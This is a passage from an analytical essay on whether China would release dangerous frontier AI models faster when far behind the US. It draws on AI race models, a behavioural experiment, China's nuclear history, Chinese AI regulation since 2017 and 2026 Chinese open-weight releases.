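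Other models do not make that assumption. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower's AI is a separate source of global catastrophe, and how well the follower controls that danger depends on its safety knowledge. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe can likewise begin at any lab. If either model is right, a follower that takes more care makes everyone safer even while it is behind.

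Gan also offers an argument for openness as a way to slow the labs down. In the paper's main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. If every lab instead published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would also take 69 months.

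Chinese open-weight releases fall well short of this, because they come after a delay and a finished model doesn't reveal everything its developers learned in making it. A follower's findings would also do little to slow a leader who is generations ahead and publishes nothing. The figures come from an illustrative scenario in which racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, so they are not forecasts.

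Fudenberg and Koh separately consider the delay between building a model and deploying it. Suppose this delay is always *L* months, and each firm can see its rival's progress only after deployment. A firm that secretly abandons restraint can then race for *L* months before anyone notices, and gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. With a four-month delay and *g* at 0.5, the lead equals two months of full-speed progress.

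In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, restraint fails at low danger and can survive at high danger, however long the delay between finishing an AI model and deploying it. At intermediate danger, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough, which is why Fudenberg and Koh recommend that companies reveal what their internal models can do. For China, a US company's hidden progress therefore makes restraint harder to trust. But the race model fixes the same delay for both sides, so it can't be used to predict whether Beijing would shorten its own review of a finished AI model to deploy it sooner.

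### How long the race will last

A follower's behaviour may also depend on how soon it expects the race to end. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers who can work safely or skip precautions and move faster. Developers earn something at each step, and whoever finishes first gets a large prize.

If the finish is near, the prize matters most. When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, everyone would be better off working safely once the risk of a setback exceeds 33%, but developers tend to keep skipping precautions until the risk reaches about 78%. If the finish is far off, earnings along the way matter more, and safe developers do better under a wider range of conditions.

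A Chinese leadership that sees AI as a technology to spread over decades is in the long race. If it came to believe that superintelligence was two years away, it would be in the short race, where the same gap would give it more reason to cut corners. The developers in this model aren't generations apart, however. In the main version, a setback harms only the developer who took the risk, though Han and colleagues found that their results also held when the harm was shared.

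### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a game based on this model. They recruited 471 participants online between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% were from South Africa.

Each participant ran a company in a technological race against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 units more than Safe in that round, whatever the other player chose. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

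The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk. The researchers set the maximum at 10% for one group, 60% for another and 90% for a third. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three rounds out of nine therefore faced a 20% chance of losing everything.

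From the second round on, participants chose the risky option, Unsafe, 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and found no difference between them. They added the 10% group later, and it differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

Before the race, participants also chose one of six gambles, from a sure payment to a coin toss between 2 and 70 units. People who preferred risky gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

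The researchers then looked at what had happened earlier in each race. The table shows the estimates from their fullest analysis, converted into probabilities for someone who would otherwise have an even chance of choosing Unsafe. The first two rows apply after a participant has just chosen Safe, and the second applies only if the rival also chose Safe.

| What changes | Effect on the log-odds of Unsafe | Chance of Unsafe, starting from 50% | Statistical significance |
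|---|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round | +0.607 | 65% | Strong (*p* = 0.002) |
| The participant is one more step behind | +0.296 | 57% | Borderline (*p* = 0.048) |
| The participant chose Unsafe in the first round | +0.217 | 55% | Not significant at 5% |
| The maximum risk is 60% instead of 10% | −0.132 | 47% | Not significant |
| The maximum risk is 90% instead of 10% | −0.191 | 45% | Not significant |
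| The participant prefers a gamble one level riskier | −0.023 | 49% | Not significant |

Being one step behind had a larger estimated effect than raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90%, and about half the effect of seeing the rival choose Unsafe.

The result about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It holds after both players chose Safe, but the estimated effect reverses after a participant's own Unsafe choice. If the participant had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being one step further behind lowered the chance of another Unsafe choice from 50% to about 46%. In a simpler analysis that averaged over these situations, position had no clear effect, and players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The result is also borderline. It is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out the first-round choice (*p* = 0.113), and it just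 misses significance in the kind of analysis the researchers had preregistered (*p* = 0.064).

The game's rules gave trailing players another reason to choose Unsafe. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so someone who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 units every round at no risk. A state that releases a dangerous model has no such protection, because hackers could use a Chinese model against Chinese banks whether China was ahead or behind. So the experiment can't show how the side behind weighs a risk that both sides face.

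The gaps between players were also small. One Unsafe choice gained half a step on a rival who chose Safe, and in an average race a player who always chose Unsafe would finish with 13.5 steps, only 4.5 more than one who always chose Safe. Someone a step or two behind could realistically catch up by taking risks, but a country two or three generations behind can't catch up by releasing a model with fewer checks, because the release doesn't improve the model.

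The participants were also individuals playing for a few pounds, whereas ministries, regulators and rival companies shape a Chinese model release. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the findings about position and the rival's behaviour came from exploratory analysis and don't establish cause and effect.

The firmest finding is the tendency to copy a rival's unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players imitate whichever strategy earns most. With a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start Safe and then copy the rival. If governments behave at all like this, the care American companies take in releasing their models may affect China more than the size of their lead does.

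### Other evidence on trailing competitors

Earlier contest experiments partly support the idea that losing makes people reckless. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review, participants often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the reward. But the effect varies with the rules, the competitor's relative standing, gender and earlier results.

Evidence about states is thinner. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that automating nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Such a state accepts a higher risk of a terrible accident because it fears it could not otherwise strike back. A state that trails in AI faces no similar pressure to publish its models. Rendall and colleagues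 also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

### What the models predict for China

For a lead of two or three generations, I find Stafford and colleagues' model the most useful because the laggard in it can choose between deploying and waiting. It suggests that China would be most tempted to gamble on deploying when its AI models were good enough to have a real chance of changing the outcome. That fits a gap of several months better than one of two years. A very large lead would then make China less likely to rush, unless Beijing thought American dominance almost as bad as a disaster and still saw some chance of preventing it.

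This result doesn't undermine Ottinger's harm argument, which depends on whether a weaker model adds danger, not on whether China has a chance of winning. In the race models, whether a weaker model adds danger is an assumption rather than a finding.

| Model or experiment | Assumption that matters | Prediction for a state several generations behind |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The race ends when someone builds the first AI, and a disaster harms everyone | It doesn't cut safety to compete, and the leader can afford to be careful |
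| Emery-Xu and colleagues | States know how far apart they are | It competes less |
| Patent-race models | Research is costly and only the winner gets the prize | It slackens or drops out, but its caution could go either way |
| Stafford and colleagues | A weaker technology may still win, and a disaster harms both sides | It waits if it has almost no chance, and gambles if it has some chance and dreads defeat |
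| Han and colleagues | Developers can gain speed by skipping precautions | It cuts corners if the finish is near and the risk moderate, though the model doesn't test large gaps |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Only the most capable AI creates danger | It develops at full speed at any gap, but can't choose to deploy sooner |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | The follower's AI is dangerous too, and it learns from the leader | It develops at full speed and adds to the danger, with no separate choice about release |
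| Fernández Domingos and Han | Only a winning or tied player can suffer a setback, and gaps are small | It may take somewhat more risk, but the experiment has no gap this large |

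## How China acted when it was behind before

China has trailed the United States in a dangerous technology before. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, 19 years after the Americans. For more than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, no Chinese chatbot matched the best American ones. Both times China worked hard to catch up but was much slower to deploy the results. Its reasons for waiting were different each time, which affects what we can infer from either case about a Chinese Mythos.

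### The race to the bomb

Mao Zedong said in 1956 that China needed the atomic bomb if it didn't want other countries to bully it. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010) concludes from many such remarks that Chinese leaders wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter a nuclear attack and to withstand threats of one, and never saw them as a way to win wars. The Soviet Union helped until June 1959, when Nikita Khrushchev ended the support because Mao's willingness to risk nuclear war alarmed him. China carried on alone and called the effort Project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet decision.

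China's nuclear weapons programme took priority over almost everything else. Zhao (2026) notes in *The Bomb is Back* that lavish spending on it continued through the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign of 1958 to 1962, while at least 30 million people starved to death. Many government officials opposed continuing the programme. Nobody told the soldiers who supported the test site about the dangers of radiation, probably to maintain secrecy. China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

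China was racing to build nuclear weapons and sacrificed some safety, though perhaps less than outsiders feared. Japanese professor Takada Jun estimated that fallout from the Chinese tests killed at least 190,000 people. Zhao thinks the true number is probably much lower, because newer research by physicist Hui Zhang puts the largest explosions at least two kilometres above the ground, where they throw up far less radioactive dust.

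The Soviet Union had also raced to build when it was behind. It began constructing its first reactor for bomb plutonium in November 1945 and had its first plutonium in February 1949, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*. When it tested a bomb later that year, the United States already had 200 (Vaynman and Williams, 2005). The haste contributed to high radiation doses among workers at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* puts their average external dose at around 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953, at least 40 times what workers there have received in recent decades. *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* also attributes the exposures to crude technology and ignorance of what radiation does to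 the body. The Soviet Union kept building after it had the bomb, and by the mid-1980s its arsenal was more than fifty times the size of China's. Being behind the Americans therefore can't by itself explain how either country behaved.

### Decades with a small arsenal

After its first test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and declared that it opposed arms races. It then deployed very little. It had no missile that could reach Washington or Moscow until the early 1980s, and reportedly only four by the early 1990s. These missiles, DF-5s, stood in fixed silos and needed long, dangerous fuelling before launch, so an enemy might well have destroyed them first. China's one missile submarine had not made a deterrent patrol by the mid-1990s.

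Chinese leaders accepted this weakness even under direct threat. In the summer of 1969, after border clashes, the Soviet Union openly threatened China's nuclear facilities. Mao told the army to prepare for nuclear war, but according to Fravel and Medeiros, China still did not develop a robust deterrent against the Soviet Union.

In at least one case, China developed a weapon and then chose not to deploy it. The weapon was a neutron bomb, which kills mainly through radiation, and Chinese scientists developed it in 1988. Deng Xiaoping and other senior officials made the decision, and they also cancelled two types of battlefield warhead. Zhao reports that they thought such weapons were too easy to use and that China needed to concentrate on deterrence.

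### Doctrine, poverty or technical limits

Scholars disagree about why China's nuclear arsenal stayed so small. Fravel and Medeiros emphasise the beliefs of Mao and Deng, who thought that a few warheads would deter anyone, as long as some could survive an attack and hit back. In 1978 Deng asked for strategic weapons that were "few but capable". China had enough nuclear material for a larger arsenal, and from the early 1980s it also had more money and expertise, but its leaders kept to the same idea.

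Fravel and Medeiros also attribute part of China's slowness to the state of its military. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's political campaign of 1966 to 1976, nearly halted military research, and the missile force did not study nuclear strategy seriously until the 1980s. As a result, few people were in a position to argue for a different approach.

Zhao gives more weight to poverty. Mao saw little point in a poor country competing with much richer ones, and Zhao argues that Chinese leaders settled for a small nuclear arsenal because they couldn't hope to match the superpowers. Deng's government didn't even spend enough for the DF-5 missile to reach the United States reliably.

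Technical limits are a weaker explanation for China's nuclear restraint. In *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, Zhang finds that China could make smaller and lighter warheads than some outsiders had suggested. China also did not put the neutron bomb into service after its scientists had solved the technical problem.

Doctrine and poverty would each have kept China's nuclear arsenal small in 1970, so the early decades can't show which mattered more. The arsenal hardly grew in the 1990s and 2000s even as the economy did, so poverty can't be the whole reason. Since the arsenal is no longer small, doctrine can't fully explain its size either.

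### The recent build-up

The table shows how late the growth came. The 1974 and 1985 figures come from Fravel and Medeiros, the 2013 figure from *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013), the 2020 figure from the Pentagon, and the 2024 figure from CSIS's *Global Nuclear Warhead Totals*. The rest come from *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, both by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025, 2026).

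| Year | Estimated Chinese warheads |
|---|---|
| 1974 | 75 |
| 1985 | Up to 151 |
| 2013 | About 250 |
| 2020 | Low 200s |
| 2024 | 500 |
| 2025 | About 600 |
| 2026 | About 620 |

China has never published the size of its arsenal, and researchers count in different ways, so the dip in estimates between 2013 and 2020 doesn't show that China got rid of warheads. American forecasts have often been far too high. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, more than twice the Pentagon's count for that year.

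The Pentagon now expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Reaching that from 620 would take about 95 new warheads a year, but the independent estimate rose by only about 20 between March 2025 and July 2026. Kristensen and colleagues still think the growth the Pentagon expects is possible. Satellite pictures leave little doubt that the arsenal is growing, since China has been building 320 missile silos in its northern deserts since March 2020.

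China began the build-up when it was closer to the United States than it had been for most of its nuclear history. According to Zhao, the United States has around 3,700 operational warheads, about six times China's total, down from more than fifty times in the mid-1980s. This fits the discouragement effect in patent races, since China tried harder once it had some chance of catching up. But the timing may be a coincidence, because China also became richer as the gap narrowed.

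American progress in other weapons may also explain China's nuclear buildup. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that new US military capabilities might prevent China from striking back after an attack, which would put strong pressure on it to expand its force. On this account, Beijing tolerated a huge American lead in warheads as long as its small arsenal was enough to retaliate, and started building more when it feared that would change. A similar fear about AI would have to concern something China already relies on, such as the security of its banks or military networks, rather than just a higher American benchmark score.

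Zhao puts more weight on Xi Jinping, who believes that a stronger arsenal will stabilize relations with the United States. Zhao also argues that individual leaders have changed the programme's direction more than outsiders tend to assume. If that is right, Mao's and Deng's patience is a poor guide to what Xi would do about AI.

Even during the build-up, China has been slower to deploy nuclear weapons than to build them. Kristensen and colleagues think it keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, separate from the missiles that would carry them. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into the new silos and wants to be able to launch them on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. Kristensen and colleagues could not confirm widespread loading from commercial satellite images, and they see little evidence that China has abandoned its no-first-use policy.

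### Warheads and weights

The nuclear case is good evidence that Beijing can race to build a technology and then deploy it slowly. Beijing did so for decades, under two very different leaders, and sometimes while the other side was threatening to attack. The case is much weaker evidence about model releases, because a state keeps control of a warhead it puts on a missile, while publishing a model's weights is more like publishing the design of a bomb.

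Deng told foreign visitors in 1975 that China did not advocate the spread of nuclear weapons, but opposed nuclear monopolies even more strongly. Chinese officials now talk about AI in a similar way, presenting China as the country that shares while America shuts others out. But China's nuclear programme was extremely secret, and for decades many officers in the missile force couldn't tell their own families what they worked on. If Beijing came to see Mythos-level models mainly as weapons, the nuclear precedent suggests the state would keep such a model to itself, whatever officials said about openness.

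But in 2023 Beijing treated chatbots as commercial products that might produce content it objected to, so its AI rules are a better guide to how it handles model releases.

### Confidence and the crackdown

In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan detail Sheehan's idea that Beijing is stricter with technology companies when it feels confident than when it feels behind. They divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. If the pattern holds, a US lead of two or three generations should make Chinese regulators more lenient.

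From 2020 to late 2022, many people in the Communist Party believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, or even passed it. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and China published more AI research than any other country. During those years, the state cracked down on the country's largest technology companies. Regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi as soon as it listed in New York.

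The CAC also wrote its first major AI rules in this period. A regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, required platforms to let users switch off personalised feeds and to spread "positive energy". The Party worried that companies' algorithms would displace the news it wanted people to see. Another regulation, in force from January 2023, required labels on deepfakes and other synthetic media.

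Singer and Sheehan argue that officials could be this strict because they were confident in Chinese AI and did not think strictness would make China lose its technological position. That is plausible, but most of the crackdown had little to do with AI. The government also wrecked the private tutoring industry, and Xi was campaigning against inequality while the Party prepared for its hundredth anniversary in 2021. Officials had several reasons to discipline rich companies, and confidence about AI may only have removed one reason to leave them alone.

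### The rules of 2023

China then had two shocks in late 2022, when the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips in October and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. According to Stanford HAI, Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, which had launched a national AI plan five years earlier.

China first reacted with more regulation. Sihao Huang, a technology policy researcher who spent that year in Beijing, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that policymakers were scrambling to respond and putting out a lot of AI rules. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI that was stricter than anything before it. The draft required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and their models' output, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible to meet.

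Scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softer wording, and companies, above all Baidu, lobbied quietly for similar changes. The final version, the Interim Measures, came out in July and took over many of these suggestions. Several clauses changed substantially:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Developing and using generative AI, as well as offering it to the public | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |
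| Training data | Developers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Developers must take effective steps to make it more so |
| When a model produces banned content | Retrain it within three months so that it doesn't happen again | Correct it, for example by retraining, with no fixed deadline |
| Approval before release | Security assessment and filing for every public service | The same, but only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |

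Under the final rules, a lab could develop and test a model internally without following the CAC's requirements, which applied only once it offered the model to the public. General chatbots still needed approval under the narrower wording because they can shape public opinion, but regulators made the check before release easier to pass.

How the rules changed also shows how being behind can influence a decision. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the new policy with a saying common in Party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. This gave people who wanted looser rules an argument that the security services would find hard to dismiss. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, signed the final rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. In the Chinese system, the order of signatures is a sign of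 influence. Beijing also postponed its plans for a general AI law.

### Three to six months

Even so, regulators held up releases for three to six months, as Sheehan recalled on ChinaTalk. Baidu, for example, offered a version of Ernie Bot by invitation in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until the end of August.

China was far behind in mid-2024. Chinese models were then getting close to GPT-4, and Huang estimated that they trailed by one and a half to two years, counting from when OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4. Counting from its release in March 2023, the lag was about 15 months. Since ChatGPT appeared, this is the nearest China's lag has come to the two or three clear generations (17 to 26 months) that Zakaria asked about.

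A lag of that size did not lead to an unrestricted release. This counts against the view that a large lead makes Beijing stop caring about checks, but it doesn't show that the lead had no effect. Regulators were approving chatbots for the first time and had to write the first set of rules, which they don't have to do again for later models. Nobody knows how long the wait would have been if Chinese labs had been level with OpenAI, though the April draft suggests it could have been longer.

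The delay also shows a limit to Ottinger's harm argument, which implies that a weaker Chinese chatbot should have added little danger in 2023 because ChatGPT was already available. The CAC feared that a chatbot would tell millions of Chinese users something forbidden about Taiwan or Tiananmen. ChatGPT had not made that harm more common, because OpenAI did not offer it in China and users there couldn't easily reach it. But someone abroad can use an American model to hack a Chinese bank even if the model isn't sold in China. American releases might therefore do more to change Beijing's mind about a Chinese Mythos than they did about Chinese chatbots.

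Approvals became more frequent once the system was running. Companies registered 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Because the rules took effect only in mid-August 2023, the monthly rate rose less sharply than the yearly totals, from about 14 to about 20. Singer and Sheehan offer an explanation unrelated to the American lead. Officials may have realised that chatbots were less dangerous than they had feared, because a chatbot answers one person at a time and a bad answer doesn't spread like a post on social media.

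### The lead or the economy

China's economy weakened just as the gap in AI opened. Growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, one of the lowest figures in decades, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the rate. Property developers were failing, and some local governments could not pay salaries. In late 2022, people had protested against the pandemic lockdowns. These problems would have given the government good reason to go easier on technology companies even without ChatGPT.

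Comparing the four periods helps a little:

| Period | How Beijing saw Chinese AI | Economy | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Very light |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in important areas | 2.3% in 2020, then 8.4% in 2021 | Much stricter |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind | 3.1% in 2022, then 5.4% in 2023 | A strict draft, then softer rules |
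| From early 2025 | Close to the frontier | Weak | Mixed |

Singer and Sheehan write that technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together until 2025, though their own description of 2017 to 2020 doesn't quite fit. The economy was growing steadily in those years, but officials thought that China was behind in AI, and regulation was light. This suggests that the AI gap matters even when the economy is healthy, but only weakly, because hardly any country had AI rules then and Chinese officials did not yet know what they would need to regulate.

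Four periods in one country are too few to separate the two causes, and Singer and Sheehan drew the boundaries between the periods when they already knew how policy had turned out. The pattern makes it somewhat more likely that a large American lead would soften Chinese rules, but it doesn't show by how much, and it includes no example of Beijing dropping its checks because China was behind.

China also kept adding rules the whole time it felt behind. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls these rules the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulation and judges that they did not dramatically slow innovation. If regulation does little to slow innovation, Chinese officials have less reason to abandon it when the US pulls ahead.

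### After DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as the best American models. According to Singer and Sheehan, this restored the technological confidence that Chinese leaders had lost in 2022, while the economy stayed weak. They argue that confidence and the economy then pulled policy in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. This makes 2025 a better test of their account than 2023. If technological confidence drives policy, control should have tightened in 2025.

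In some ways, the government tightened its control over AI. Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began to screen investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. In March, regulators adopted rules that require labels on AI-generated content from September. On ChinaTalk, Sheehan likewise said the government had become more willing to intervene since DeepSeek's success.

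None of these measures held up the release of a model. The controls on DeepSeek's staff were meant to stop knowledge and people from leaving China, while the company was giving its weights away. State companies and local governments were hurrying to install its models, which officials used, for example, in searches for missing people. Singer and Sheehan mention a possible delay to DeepSeek's next model, R2, but attribute it to a shortage of advanced chips. So the return of confidence brought more supervision of the company but did not slow its releases. This partly supports Sheehan's account, but gives little reason to think that losing confidence again would speed up releases much.

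Singer and Sheehan also describe a kind of confidence that has the opposite effect. The CAC approved chatbots more quickly as it became surer that it could control what they say about politics. Confidence in Chinese technology can therefore lead officials to want more control, while confidence in their own tests can lead them to allow more releases. Officials have had years of practice in testing for forbidden speech but very little in testing for hacking. Relaxing control over speech was also less risky, because one bad answer reaches one person, whereas one person with a Mythos-level model can attack a whole company. Beijing is likely to hold such a model back for longer if the CAC can't tell what it can do, however far ahead the US is.

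## What Chinese labs and regulators did in 2026

Between April and December 2026 the American lead seemed to grow and shrink twice, so the year offers a rough test of whether China releases models faster when it is further behind. Chinese labs published model weights throughout. In the first half of the year officials talked about limiting foreign access to the best models, but the export rules they drafted in October would barely affect open releases.

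### The releases

Zakaria said on ChinaTalk that American models had been pulling further ahead in quality and size in the months before July. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 changed that impression. In September, DeepSeek said that V4.1 Flash, the smallest model in a new family, was better than V4 Pro, its existing flagship.

| Model | Announced | Weights | Signs of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
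| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | By early July | Open | No visible delay |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Mid-July | Promised for 27 July | A wait of a week or two |
| V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 10 September | Open the same day | No visible delay |
| V4.1 Flash, updated | 17 October | Open with the release | No visible delay |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | By 20 October | Open | No visible delay |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 23 October | Open by early December | A longer wait, and less hacking data |

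Zakaria called unrestricted release the status quo, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had simply appeared. A lab that posts its weights on the day it announces a model can't post them much sooner, so a larger American lead could only shorten delays that a lab or a regulator had introduced. There were few such delays in 2026.

Ottinger thought Moonshot's delay in releasing Kimi K3's weights might show that labs were thinking harder about safety. The delay also makes commercial sense, because anyone who wants to use a model before its weights are out has to pay the company that made it. Zhang pointed out that Kimi K3 cost more to use than earlier Chinese open models. A delay of a week or two is useful for sales but very short for patching a country's banks and power grid.

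Moonshot was more careful with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it had cut hacking data, and it opened access to the model before publishing the weights. MiniMax went further and held back some of M4's abilities from the public. These are the closest to a staged release so far.

DeepSeek did not hesitate to publish V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model. It published the October update one day after the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on large models. But V4.1 Flash is less worrying than Moonshot's models. Even the updated version scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on seven of the 11 benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*).

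### Why the labs hurry

Chinese labs have reasons to release quickly whatever American labs do, most obviously competition with each other. DeepSeek sold V4.1 Flash for as little as 15 cents per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and the shares of its Chinese rivals MiniMax and Alibaba fell after the release. Schneider said in July that Z.ai's shares had dropped 45% in a month and blamed Kimi K3. A lab that waits for permission while its rivals release models can lose customers to them.

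Labs also replace their models quickly. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about 14 weeks after Kimi K3. At that pace, a lab that holds back a finished model for two weeks loses about a seventh of the time it has to earn money from that model, and a two-month government review would take up more than half.

DeepSeek used to avoid this pressure because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could fund it with his hedge fund's profits. By July it had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, which helped him keep control. In October it reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Outside investors will presumably want revenue sooner than Liang did.

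Labs are short of computing power too. Riley reports that DeepSeek's service for developers failed for nearly five hours on 15 October, and that some experts blamed a lack of capacity. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) says that DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs, while Huawei has chips but no leading lab to prove that they work. The two companies therefore help each other. On 30 September DeepSeek released software that lets programmers run its tools on Huawei's Ascend chips. In December it also released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

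Publishing weights eases Chinese labs' hardware shortage because other companies can run the model on their own machines. The Jamestown Foundation adds that developers around the world improve open models for free, which partly makes up for the missing hardware. Tighter American chip controls would widen the US lead and also give Chinese labs more reason to publish, because they could serve fewer customers themselves. Labs might therefore release more openly as the gap grew even if nobody in Beijing had reacted to it, so a correlation between the lead and openness could be misleading.

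Some of the openness seems to be sincere. Ottinger visited several labs and heard researchers say that openness was "in our blood", because they had learned their trade from free software and wanted to give something back. At Moonshot, Ottinger found people relaxed and seemingly not very worried about making money. In October DeepSeek gave away DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models cheaply, which a company that cared only about profit would probably have kept. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, cite estimates that DeepSeek earned a gross margin of up to 90% with DeepInfer, and they expect other companies to adopt it and push prices down.

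The public promises are harder to interpret. In July, within days of the Reuters report on possible restrictions, the head of MiniMax pledged 1% of the company's market value to open source, and a memo in which Z.ai's founder promised to stay open appeared on social media. Kevin Xu pointed out on ChinaTalk that executives like these have good contacts with regulators, and took their promises as a sign that the government had no objection. Schneider thought they might instead be defending openness against a government that was having doubts about it. Given the timing, Schneider's reading seems at least as likely to me.

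### Leaks, speeches and rules

The state gave many signals about releases during the year, but few of them were binding.

| Date | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Reuters reported talks about limiting overseas access to top models | Leak |
| About the same day | A Chinese official at a UN meeting in Geneva committed China to open source | Speech |
| Mid-July | The CAC made MiniMax add safeguards against malicious code | Enforcement against one company |
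| Mid-July | Rules on AI companions took effect | Binding, but not about frontier models |
| July | Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai | Speech |
| 16 October | Companies had to start registering some transfers of technology abroad | Binding |
| 16 October | Two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft |
| 22 October | A state-media account wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration | Unofficial statement |

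According to the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) notes that the limits might have covered open-weight as well as closed models. Officials also considered treating the theft or leak of model technology as an offence under the National Security Law of 2015, and limiting who could fund AI start-ups.

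Sheehan thought the choice of ministries mattered. As Sheehan remembered the report, the officials in the room came from the Commerce Ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, neither of which tests models. Before the United States forced a sale of TikTok, China had added recommendation algorithms to its export control list, which gave it a veto over the deal. Sheehan suspected that the Commerce Ministry wanted a similar veto over AI companies, but doubted that Beijing would restrict open models widely, because it gains so much abroad from presenting itself as the open AI power. If Beijing did slow the release of open models, Sheehan expected it to say that China was still sharing and was only doing some security checks first.

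### Xi's speech

Xi appeared at the World AI Conference for the first time, and his 20-minute speech was his fullest statement on AI so far. He encouraged open source and sharing. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, and wanted AI to always remain under human control. He set no thresholds or deadlines and gave no instructions about particular models.

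The ChinaTalk staff disagreed about whom he was addressing. Ottinger thought he wanted to reassure Chinese researchers who feared a crackdown like the one on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Zakaria suspected he was warning labs that were thinking of closing their models. Zhang thought he was praising open source but not criticizing closed models, and doubted that the speech contained orders for the CAC. Much of the speech's language had been standard in Chinese policy documents since about 2022.

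Schneider advised foreigners not to rely on Xi's speech praising open source. In January 2017, Xi told the World Economic Forum in Davos that China was open for business, and within weeks China began putting economic pressure on South Korea over an American missile defence system. The later speech shows that he was willing to praise open source in public days after Kimi K3 came out, when the gap between US and Chinese models looked small, but not what he would do after a serious attack.

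### The October export rules

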